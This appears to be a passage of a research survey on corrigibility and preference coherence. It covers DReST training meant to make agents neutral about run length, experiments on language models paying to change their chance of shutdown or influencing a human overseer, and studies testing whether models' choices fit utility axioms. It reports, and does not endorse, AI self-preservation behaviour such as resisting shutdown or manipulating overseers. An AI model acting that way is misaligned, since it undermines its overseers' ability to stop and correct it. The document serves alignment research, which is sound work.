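Thornley and his coauthors define preferences by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random, though not necessarily with equal probabilities. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) rejects Wentworth's alternative, in which an agent that lacks a preference keeps what it has, partly because some choices have no status quo.

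### A reward that discourages repetition

Ordinary reinforcement learning would teach an agent to pick whichever run length gives more reward. Thornley and his coauthors designed a reward that prevents this and tested it in gridworlds, small boards where an agent moves one square at a time. In their main example, a run ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

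The agent plays the same gridworld many times in a series. In the i-th run, the reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

- m is the largest total value the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose, so c/m is the share it got.
- N is how many earlier runs in the series had that length.
- k is the number of lengths available.
- λ is a constant between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, each earlier run of the same length cuts the reward by a tenth.
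- (i − 1)/k is how often each length would have come up so far if the agent had spread its choices evenly. Subtracting it stops the reward from shrinking as the series goes on.

This is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. With two possible lengths and λ = 0.9, the best coin gives a reward of 1 in the first run, whichever length the agent picks. If that run was long, the best coin in the second run gives 0.9^(1 − ½) = 0.949 if the run is long again and 0.9^(0 − ½) = 1.054 if it is short. The table extends this calculation to four runs and omits a small extra discount for delay.

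| Run | Always long | Alternating | Fair coin toss, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.949 | 1.054 | 1.001 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 1 | 1.003 |
| 4 | 0.854 | 1.054 | 1.004 |
| Total | 3.70 | 4.11 | 4.01 |

The agent would earn the most by alternating, but it can't tell from its observations which run it is in, so it has to use the same probabilities every time. If it chooses a long run with probability p, it earns an average of 0.949 + 2p(1 − p) × 0.105 in the second run, which is highest when p is ½.

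Two scores measure how well an agent has learned this. If C is the total value of the coins it collects and both sums run over the available lengths l, then

usefulness = Σ Pr(l) × E[C | l] / max E[C | l]

neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) × log₂ Pr(l).

Usefulness is the average share of coins the agent collects, out of those it could have collected in the time it had. Neutrality measures how random the agent's choice of length is. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split, 0.47 for a 90–10 split and 0 if the agent always picks the same length. An agent that always presses the button and takes the coin worth 3 has a usefulness of 1 and a neutrality of 0.

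Thornley and his coauthors prove that in any series of more than one run, a policy that maximizes expected total reward gets the highest possible score on both measures. The factor in front of c/m is always positive, so collecting more of the available coins always increases the reward. When the agent collects them all, c/m equals 1 for every length. The reward for each length then depends only on how often the agent has repeated it, and the agent maximizes its expected total reward by making the lengths equally likely.

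### From one gridworld to hundreds

In the first experiment, Thornley and colleagues used a simple learning method that stores separate action probabilities for each situation. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten "default" agents whose reward was simply the value of the coins they collected, each for 2,048 series of 64 runs. By the end of training, the default agents averaged 0.936 for usefulness and 0.199 for neutrality, while the DReST agents averaged 0.900 and 0.995. The DReST agents pressed the button about half the time and took the best coin whether or not they had pressed it. They also learned to collect coins about as quickly as the default agents. But each agent learned only one gridworld, so the experiment could not show whether the pattern carries over to new ones.

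Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds, which they made by rotating, reflecting and shifting 34 designs, and tested them on gridworlds made from separate designs. They used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and trained five agents with each combination of algorithm and reward for 100 million moves.

| Agents | Usefulness in training | Usefulness in test | Neutrality in training | Neutrality in test |
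|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, default | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.845 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.839 | 0.769 |

A 79–21 split would give a neutrality of about 0.74, so the agents still chose fairly randomly in gridworlds they had never seen. Varied training helped a lot, as PPO agents trained on only the 34 original designs had a test neutrality of 0.524 after 20 million moves, compared with 0.805 for those trained on all 976.

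Cullen and colleagues were surprised to find that DReST agents were more useful than default agents in the test. They suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training gridworlds too closely. I would not put much weight on this advantage, partly because for PPO they tried 48 combinations of settings with DReST and only 18 with the default reward. An agent's usefulness also depends on which lengths it picks, since some may be easier to play well.

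### Paying to influence shutdown

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses at random between long and short runs need not choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because a deployed agent never chooses between a run that is certainly short and one that is certainly long. Resisting might make a long run 99% likely and complying might make it 1% likely, but both lengths remain possible either way.

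They argue that a competent agent with no preference between lengths won't give anything up to shift these probabilities. In their analogy, an ice cream shop picks your free flavor by spinning a wheel, and for a dollar the server will bias the wheel toward any flavor you like. If you have no preference between the flavors, you keep your dollar. They call the corresponding condition for agents Neutrality. It applies when two gambles, X and Y, could produce the same run lengths. If the agent likes what X offers at least as much as what Y offers for every length, and prefers it for some length, then it chooses X, however likely each gamble makes each length. I'll call this the no-payment condition, to distinguish it from the neutrality score. Resisting shutdown nearly always uses time or computing power that could have gone into the task, so an agent that meets the condition would nearly always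 comply.

One step in their proof assumes Negative Dominance, which Lederman showed to conflict with a version of independence. Another relies on the agent avoiding dominated policies. An agent that chooses between flavors at random when the choice is free, but pays to bias the wheel when it isn't, could get the same overall chances without paying by changing its free choices. Thornley and his coauthors expect training to remove such waste. They therefore accept the coherence argument's premise that capable agents will avoid needless losses, and use it to predict the behavior of an agent that isn't an expected utility maximizer.

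The June 2026 revision of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tested this prediction on two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned with DReST on 2,048 prompts about tasks such as writing a policy memo. Each prompt offered a better and a worse result for both a short run and a long run, and every result was certain. The test used 500 similar prompts about other kinds of tasks.

In another 500 prompts, the models can give something up to change their chances of being shut down early. In one of these prompts, the model is drafting a speech for a mayor.

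| | Chance of a short run | Score if short | Chance of a long run | Score if long | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the timing alone | 60% | 4 | 40% | 9 | 6.0 |
| Spend time on changing it | 30% | 3 | 70% | 8 | 6.5 |

A model that maximizes its expected score pays, while one that meets the no-payment condition doesn't, because paying lowers its score for both lengths.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
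|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Neutrality | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Average probability of paying | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying is the likelier choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The models had trained only on outcomes that were certain, so their behavior with gambles is evidence for the prediction. Llama's figure fell from 0.42 to 0.23, whereas training that only made the models more random would have moved it toward 0.5. But the condition requires that the models never pay. By the team's definition, a model that pays 30% of the time on some prompt has no preference there for leaving the timing alone.

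On control prompts, Qwen behaved much as the condition requires. It tended to change the timing of shutdown when this improved its score for both lengths, and was close to indifferent when the change didn't affect either score. Llama was reluctant to change the timing even when doing so would have improved both scores. It may have learned not to interfere with shutdown, which is safe in these prompts but isn't the preference the team was trying to teach.

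The revised study compares the trained models with the originals, so some of the change could come from fine-tuning on such prompts with any reward. In April, Cullen and colleagues had more directly compared DReST with an ordinary reward, using a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. In 100 prompts about influencing a human overseer, the version trained with the ordinary reward influenced the overseer 91% of the time, and the DReST version 47% of the time.

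### A gap or a tie

Choosing at random could just mean that an agent is indifferent, so we need the small-improvement test. In one gridworld, DReST agents always took a coin worth 2 over a coin worth 1 in a long run, but chose at random between the long run with the coin worth 2 and a short run with a coin worth 1. They also chose at random in another gridworld, where both lengths offered a coin worth 1. Indifference in both cases would make the two long runs equally good, but the agents preferred the one with the coin worth 2. This pattern therefore indicates a gap in preferences. But Thornley and colleagues trained separate agents for the two gridworlds, so no single agent showed the whole pattern. The later networks and language models come closer, since each one chose at random across many tasks with different rewards.

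Dividing by m gives the best short run and the best long run the same reward, which allows another explanation of the agent's behavior. Perhaps the agent wants the largest possible share of the available coins and chooses at random when two shares are equal. This explanation fits the gridworld results with complete preferences, but only if the description of an outcome includes the coins the agent could have collected. If we define outcomes in advance by run length and coin collected, no utility function fits the results.

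Thornley and his coauthors also trained agents without dividing by m. One length offered a coin worth 1, and the other a coin worth anything from 0.01 to 100. With λ = 0.9, neutrality stayed above 0.5 whenever the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. This means that the agents chose each length at least 11% of the time, even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other.

DReST multiplies the reward by 0.9 for each extra repeat, so after about 22 more long runs than short ones, a coin worth 10 in a long run earns no more reward than a coin worth 1 in a short run. The total reward is a sum over the series of runs, and the optimal policy maximizes its expected value. If we take whole series as outcomes, an agent with that policy is an expected utility maximizer that trades off coins against variety in run length. It escapes the coherence argument only if we take single runs as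 outcomes.

Single runs are still a reasonable choice of outcome. Thornley and his coauthors stated their condition in terms of runs before training any agents, and they didn't change the list of outcomes to fit the agents' behavior. Also, nobody counts repeats after training. The two descriptions would predict different behavior if an agent could remember its earlier runs. It would alternate between lengths if it valued variety across the series, but could go on choosing at random if it had a genuine gap in its preferences. The gridworld experiments can't show which description is right, because the agents didn't know which run they were in.

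### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that agents of this kind give up performance for safety. He compares them to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off not paying, whether or not he goes to jail. The dodger overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does its best for each possible run length but ignores its ability to change the length. In Thorstad's example, pressing a button extends a two-move run by three moves and lets the agent collect more coins. A neutral agent still takes the short run about half the time, however many coins the long run offers. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss because it compares the agent only with others that had the same amount of time.

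Thorstad acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues knew their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They chose it because an agent that collected the most coins overall would have to prefer longer runs in many gridworlds, and they fear that such an agent would resist shutdown. They also expect a deployed agent to act like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect how long it will run. Such an agent would have no reason to choose at random between finishing a job and stopping early.

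This answers Thorstad's coin example better than his general point. Refusing to make a sacrifice for more time lowers the expected score for the mayor's speech from 6.5 to 6.0. If the long-run scores were 90 and 80 instead of 9 and 8, refusing would lower it from 56.9 to 38.4. Developers could still give the agent more time, and many would rather make that decision themselves. The team plans to measure how well such agents perform overall.

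An agent that reasons like the tax dodger also violates independence. Let X be leaving the timing of the speech alone and Y be paying to change it. Let Z be another task, with equal chances of a short run that scores 10 and a long run that scores 0. Suppose the agent ranks gambles over runs of the same length by their expected score.

| | Expected score if short | Expected score if long |
|---|---|---|
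| X | 4 | 9 |
| Y | 3 | 8 |
| Even chance of X or Z | 6.73 | 4.00 |
| Even chance of Y or Z | 7.38 | 4.67 |

The no-payment condition makes the agent prefer X to Y, but mixing in Z reverses the preference. This is because Y rarely leads to a short run, so a short run under the gamble that mixes Y and Z probably came from Z and scored 10. A long run under that gamble probably came from Y and scored 8.

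This exposes the agent to the same kind of money pump as Buchak's agents. If a coin toss decides whether it gets Z or a choice between X and Y, a sophisticated agent would give up a little of its score beforehand to commit itself to Y, because it would otherwise take X. A resolute agent would avoid this loss. Petersen's guarantees don't cover this case, because they assume that an agent's preferences stay the same as chance events unfold.

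### Small tasks and capable agents

These experiments support the claim that training can produce the same-length pattern, but they are much weaker evidence that a capable agent would keep it. The gridworld agents make one choice of length per run, so nobody has tested them on a series of swaps like the completeness pump. Thornley's rule for avoiding needless losses requires an agent to remember what it has turned down, but these agents observe only their position, the remaining coins and the button, and have no such memory. The agents also can't rewrite themselves, so we can't tell whether they would keep the gaps in their preferences if they could.

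Thornley and his coauthors have two reasons to expect the pattern to last in larger systems. Developers can easily observe how long a run lasted, so they are unlikely to reward the wrong behavior by mistake. The condition is also much simpler than human values, so an agent may be more likely to apply it correctly in unfamiliar situations. Cullen and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis. They plan to compare how well the condition and its alternatives carry over to new settings, and to test agents that operate computers and browse websites.

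In the meantime, they suggest that AI companies add DReST to their existing training environments and give agents a visible way to stop early or ask for more time. The companies would need to estimate m, the best possible result for each length, but the experiment with unequal coins suggests that a rough estimate is enough.

It may be harder to keep capable agents from telling the runs apart. If an agent could leave itself notes or find some other trace of its earlier runs, it could earn more reward under DReST by alternating between lengths than by choosing at random.

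## Tests of whether language models' choices fit the axioms

Thornley and his coauthors had to train their agents to have preferential gaps, but nobody trained ordinary language models to satisfy or violate any particular axiom. Researchers can also ask these models as many questions as they like. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers have therefore asked them to choose between options and checked whether some utility function fits their choices. If the fit improves as models become more capable, that supports the forecast that advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility. Capable models that keep violating the axioms might be counterexamples.

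### What a finite set of choices can show

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns preferences over every possible lottery, but no researcher can ask about all of them. Economists who study shoppers have the same problem. Suppose a shopper spends $10 a week on apples and loaves of bread.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | What she buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
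| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $8 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $8 |

In week 1 she could have bought the week 2 basket and had $2 left for more food. If she was maximizing a utility function that always gives more food a higher value, the week 1 basket must be worth more to her. But in week 2 she could have bought the week 1 basket and had $2 left, so the week 2 basket must be worth more, which means no such function fits both purchases.

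Economists call basket X revealed preferred to basket Y if the shopper bought X when she could have afforded Y, or if a chain of such purchases leads from X to Y. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if X is revealed preferred to Y, then X cost at least as much as Y when she bought Y. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function makes every purchase the best she could afford. If she had bought 4 apples and 3 loaves in week 1, and 3 apples and 4 loaves in week 2, she would have passed, because each basket would have cost $11 in the other week, which was more than she spent.

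In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes evaluating language models with theorems of this kind. By Afriat's theorem, purchases satisfy GARP if and only if they are consistent with maximizing some utility function. If they satisfy it, no other test of the same purchases can rule out utility maximization, although new purchases could. Many utility functions usually fit the same purchases, and Andrews stresses that all of them may be terrible.

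A common measure of how serious a violation is, the Critical Cost Efficiency Index, is the fraction to which we must shrink the shopper's budget, when working out which baskets she turned down, for the contradiction to disappear. In the example the index is 0.8, because each rejected basket cost 80% of what she spent. Andrews describes a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in tasks about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average index was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people's in comparable experiments. But each task had only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets, so the model had few opportunities to contradict itself.

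GARP also doesn't restrict how an agent weighs probabilities. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito proved a similar theorem for expected utility in 2015, but according to Andrews, nobody seems to have applied it to a language model. Researchers have used less complete tests instead.

### Fitting one utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported the best-known evidence that language models are coherent. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each of 23 models which of two outcomes it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

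A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility function with noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and the model chooses x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time.

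Such functions fitted the choices of larger models better. Larger models were also more decisive, and their preferences were less often circular. In the largest models, a randomly chosen triple of outcomes had a less than 1% chance of producing a circular preference. Answering by coin toss would make that chance 25%, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. Andrews adds that the large models in their study also behaved broadly in line with expected utility.

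The coherence argument predicts this result. But no one in the experiment had a chance to exploit the models, so the result doesn't show that pressure to avoid losses removed the circular preferences.

### Noise or incoherence

A stricter test gave a less favorable result. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety. Each model compared all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, which made 12 sets of 21 questions per model and 60 sets in total.

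Wasson and colleagues read off the probability the model gave to each answer and applied three standards of transitivity.

| Standard | What it requires | Sets that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, loosely followed | In every pair, the model favors the higher-ranked wrong at least 50% of the time | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, firmly followed | The same, at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings | The model could be drawing a complete ranking at random for each choice | 13 of 60 |

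Variation counts as error around a single ranking under the first two standards, and as a change of ranking under the third. Suppose a model draws one of the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy, each with probability 1/3. It then chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, each with probability 2/3. Its majority choices form a cycle, so it fails the first standard, but it passes the third because every ranking it draws is transitive.

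A pass rate of 36 in 60 and a 1% rate of circles measure different things. A set of seven principles contains 35 triples and fails if even one is circular, so a low rate of circles can make many sets fail. If each triple had an independent 1.5% chance of being circular, about 59% of sets would pass. This is a rough estimate, because circles tend to cluster. By comparison, a model that chose by coin toss would pass about one set in 416.

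Presentation order is a more serious problem. In 26 of 30 cases, swapping which wrong came first changed the model's ranking or the places where it violated transitivity. At one level of severity, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in one order and the second least bad in the other.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the first and third standards, with similar rankings. Gemini's average passed the third standard, though none of its individual sets did.

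| | x over y | y over z | x over z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Second order | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Each order produces a preference cycle, but the cycles run in opposite directions, and averaging them gives a transitive ranking of x over y over z.

Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders of the options, which could have produced some of the coherence they found. Averaging makes sense if a model with no preference always picks the first option, as a person might when told to choose, because it then gives the correct figure of 50%. But if the order changes what the model prefers, averaging hides the inconsistency.

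### Reasoning and size

Wasson's team turned reasoning off because they needed the probabilities of the first word of the answer. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without reasoning on all four axioms, and let the models answer "Indifferent".

- For completeness, they asked each question in both orders. A model failed if its answer depended on the order or if it called the options incomparable.
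- For transitivity, they asked about all three pairs in a triple and looked for circles.
- For continuity, they offered $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. The model should switch to the gamble once and not switch back.
- For independence, they mixed the same third lottery into both options and checked whether the preference reversed.

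Models that reasoned before answering complied more often, across the model families and sizes in the study.

The last two tests are weaker than they look. As Andrews notes, continuity conditions have no content when there are only finitely many options. An agent that refuses any risk of getting the worse prize violates continuity, but it would still pass because it would switch only once, taking the gamble at 100%. In both tests, Tak and colleagues told the models to maximize their monetary gain. A model can pass by following that instruction and calculating averages correctly, whatever its own preferences are.

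Even without such an instruction, a model may try to work out what the tester wants. When asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, Qwen3-8B reasoned that an AI can't receive money and that "Indifferent" was probably the correct answer, but then chose the $30.

Most of the models in the study also chose an urn with equal numbers of winning and losing balls over one with unknown proportions nearly every time. This resembles Ellsberg's pattern, but red was always the winning color. A model that assigned a lower probability to drawing red from the unknown urn would make the same choice and still maximize expected utility.

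Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes proves little, since real preferences should extend to better and worse versions of those outcomes. They took outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from worst to best. They kept 100 ladders after people and another model had checked them.

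They then compared every step of every ladder with 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model chooses step 4 over some statement half the time, it should choose step 5 over that statement at least as often. A ladder passes against a statement only if the model's rate of choosing the step over the statement never falls from one step to the next across all seven steps.

| Model | Passes without reasoning | Passes with reasoning |
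|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning mattered more than size. The smallest model with reasoning beat both larger models without it, and the middle one beat the largest in both conditions. But reasoning made GLM-4.5-Hybrid worse. Llama-3.1-8B, which is much smaller than GPT-5.4, passed 60.0% of the time without reasoning, slightly more often than GPT-5.4 did with it.

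The average pass rate over all 16 configurations was 59.5%. The models picked the higher of two steps on the same ladder about 97% of the time, but a single small fall fails the whole ladder. If each of the six steps up had an independent 8% chance of a fall, the pass rate would be about the same.

The score can also be too generous, because a model that gives the same answer at every step passes. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but its rate of choosing the ladder statement hardly changed from step to step. Ajayi and colleagues found a statistically significant trend in 58% of its comparisons, compared with 86% for GPT-5.4-Nano without reasoning, which had one of the lowest scores. Opus may have been right to ignore small improvements when one option was far better than the other, but part of its lead could still reflect how little the improvements affected its answers.

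### Wording, context and roles

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested stated probabilities instead of preferences. They gave 15 models a stock's recent returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. Using de Finetti's connection between inconsistent probabilities and guaranteed losses, they calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee:

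profit = max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ is the bettor's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The absolute values of the stakes add up to at most one dollar.

In one case, a model gave a probability of 40% to a small fall in a stock's price and 38.33% to a small rise, but 81.67% to one or the other. If the model trades bets at these probabilities, a bettor can buy one that pays a third of a dollar if there is a small fall, buy another that pays the same if there is a small rise, and sell one that pays the same if either happens. The bettor's profit is (0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833)/3 dollars, or about 1.1 cents, whatever the stock does.

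The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, though the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate.

Random variation explains little of the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the same answer in all five attempts 95% of the time. Wording had a larger effect. Irrelevant details could increase the guaranteed profit about tenfold. The profit rose when the person asking mentioned having had coffee that morning, and rose most when the person offered a gut feeling of 70%. But the model's answers became largely consistent, and the profit nearly disappeared, when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 ranges in one prompt instead of in separate conversations.

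Wording also affects fitted utilities. Mazeika and colleagues compared the values that models place on different people's lives. A reader reran their code with GPT-4o and found that one atheist's life was worth 5.9 Christian lives in the fitted utilities. When the reader changed the options to state who would die as well as who would be saved, the ratio fell to 1.4. In the original question, the model chooses which state of the world it would prefer, so it may treat the options as two pieces of news without assuming that it must sacrifice one group for the other.

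One of the study's authors replied that they had meant to ask about news, and that the new wording describes different outcomes. That is a fair defense of the measurement, but it means we can't use the original utilities to predict whom the model would save.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. They collected more than 1.2 million choices over two experiments. In one experiment, they fitted a separate utility function over 50 outcomes for each context.

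The broad order of outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But on average 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The ratio between two outcomes' utilities also varied, and for the median pair the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, but for none when writing a Reddit post or a news article.

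In the other experiment, which ranked countries, Trhlik and colleagues found that changing the context significantly altered Llama-3.3-70B's choices in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 10% and changing the sampling randomness in 5%. The smaller effect of paraphrasing may explain why Mazeika and colleagues found stable utilities when they varied only the form of the question.

Whether these differences count as incoherence depends on what we take the agent to be. Andrews suggests giving the model one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role, because it is unclear why answers in different roles should agree. For example, a model writing a Reddit post may be choosing what suits the post. But a forecaster who treats each role as a separate agent needs a separate utility function for each, and has no basis for predicting what the model will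 do in a new role. Keeping the role fixed also doesn't guarantee consistency. Andrews cites a study by Wen in which models satisfied GARP less often when given personas such as "economist".

### Why forced choice cannot find a gap

A model that must answer "A" or "B" will choose one even if it has a preferential gap between them. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used decisiveness as a stand-in for completeness, but an agent can have one without the other. An agent that is exactly indifferent between many outcomes looks indecisive even though its preferences are complete, and an agent with gaps looks decisive if it settles those choices by habit, for instance by always taking the option that mentions animals.

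Adding "Indifferent" as an answer doesn't solve the problem, because a model with a gap in its preferences could give that answer in both orders and pass the completeness test by Tak and colleagues.

The small-improvement test could detect a gap. It requires two options, X and Y, and a slightly better version of each, X⁺ and Y⁺.

1. Check that the model reliably chooses X⁺ over X and Y⁺ over Y, in both orders and several wordings.
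2. Find pairs where it has no stable preference between X and Y.
3. Offer X⁺ against Y, and Y⁺ against X. A model with a gap may still choose either.

Noise complicates the last step, because a noisy model with complete preferences may also choose X⁺ over Y only slightly more than half the time. Testing improvements to both options helps. Suppose the model chooses X⁺ over X and Y⁺ over Y 99% of the time, and an improvement doesn't change how noisy an option's utility is. If the noisy utility function described earlier fits the model, the model must choose the improved option at least 95% of the time in at least one of the two comparisons in step 3. If it chooses the improved option close to 50% of the time in both, no function of that kind fits.

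A model might instead mix rankings, placing both versions of X above both versions of Y half the time and below them otherwise. It would always prefer an improved option to its plain version, but would choose X⁺ over Y only half the time. Separate questions can't distinguish this agent, which rolls a die to pick a utility function, from one with a gap in its preferences.

None of these studies ran the small-improvement test. Ajayi and colleagues came closest, since their ladders contain the improvements and they checked that models recognized them. But they forced a choice every time and looked only for falls. A model that chose every step of a ladder over some statement exactly half the time would pass as coherent, although we would expect this pattern from a gap. They report that in most comparisons the models chose one option nearly every time, so such cases may be rare, but they did not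 count them.

### Violations that cost something

A model that fails one of these tests may also end up worse off. The shopper paid $20 in total for 6 apples and 6 loaves, but she could have bought the same food for $16 by buying each basket in the other week. She might have a preferential gap between the baskets, which would explain why she was willing to buy either, but it would not excuse wasting $4 if she knew both weeks' prices in advance. An agent that followed Petersen's rule would have compared plans for both weeks and avoided the waste.

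Andrews cites Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, who observed that language models' inconsistent probabilities and circular preferences can be turned directly into Dutch books and money pumps. Those models violate the axioms in the way Omohundro and Yudkowsky warned about.

To show that a model escapes a coherence argument, a researcher would have to offer it a series of trades in one conversation and announce the later offers in advance. In the completeness pump, for example, a model that had swapped X⁺ for Y would have to refuse to swap Y for X. Asking about each trade in a new conversation can't show whether the model would refuse, because it would have no record of what it had already given up.

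## Whether one utility function predicts what AI agents do

A utility function that fits a model's survey answers may tell us as little as the one Shah gave the twitching robot. The coherence argument is a forecast of how capable systems will act, so the function matters only if it predicts behavior it wasn't fitted to. Researchers often hold back some of the answers and check whether the function predicts them. If it does, the answers roughly follow one ranking. But the held-back questions have the same form as the others, and answering "A" or "B" has no consequences for the model. A stricter test is to fit the function in one setting and use it to predict what the model does in another.

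### Advice and effort

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs drawn from 72 entities that could receive donations. They turned each model's choices into a ranking, then checked what the model did in separate conversations.

| Behavior | Relation to the model's ranking |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to give to | Rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 |
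| Refusing to give such advice | More refusals for lower-ranked entities (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to win money for an entity | Slightly more accurate for preferred entities in two models, slightly less in one, no clear relation in two |
| Complex tasks for AI agents | No effect found |

The ranking predicted behavior less well when the behavior was less similar to the original question. Asking where a user should donate is almost the same as asking which recipient the model prefers, especially since the prompt described the decision as subjective.

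In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utility functions for seven models in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The functions predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and never below 0.889.

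Each model then entered writing competitions. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. This outcome came from either the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking. The tasks were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Three other language models compared the two entries without seeing the outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman used the same method to compare other pairs of prompts.

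| First prompt | Second prompt | Share of comparisons the first entry won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a great effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit from the preferred outcome. The effort instruction had a reliable benefit in 25 of them. Neither letting the models reason before writing their essays nor widening the gap in utility between the two outcomes made a difference. In *Do LLMs have desires*, an essay about the experiment, Ackerman mentions one exception at the largest gaps, which came entirely from the policy domain, apparently because the models did worse work for policies they ranked low.

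How an expected utility maximizer would behave here depends on whether effort lowers its utility. If it doesn't, the maximizer should write its best entry for any outcome it likes at all, so both prizes would produce equally good work. But then an instruction to try harder couldn't help, and it helped a great deal, even though both prompts in that comparison already offered funding for a children's hospital. If effort does lower its utility, the better prize should have produced more effort. The fitted utilities therefore fail to predict the models' behavior in either case, unless the models disbelieved the offer or saw no connection between effort and winning.

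One reader of Ackerman's essay suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake. Ackerman answered that harmful outcomes changed the quality of the work even though the prompts were of the same kind, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. The first point is not decisive, because a model may react to a mention of bioweapons without believing that anyone will fund them.

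Zhou and Ackerman conclude that alarming rankings, such as valuing some nationalities above others, are not necessarily a safety concern. I would apply that conclusion only to how hard a model works. A model that ranks recipients can still steer a user's donations, as Slama and colleagues found, without working any harder for the recipients it prefers.

### Choices with consequences

A choice is better evidence if the model then has to do what it chose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models pairs of tasks and required them to start on the one they picked. In one experiment, the options were a shorter and a longer version of the same task. At equal output length, the models chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as converting temperatures, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more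 capable models.

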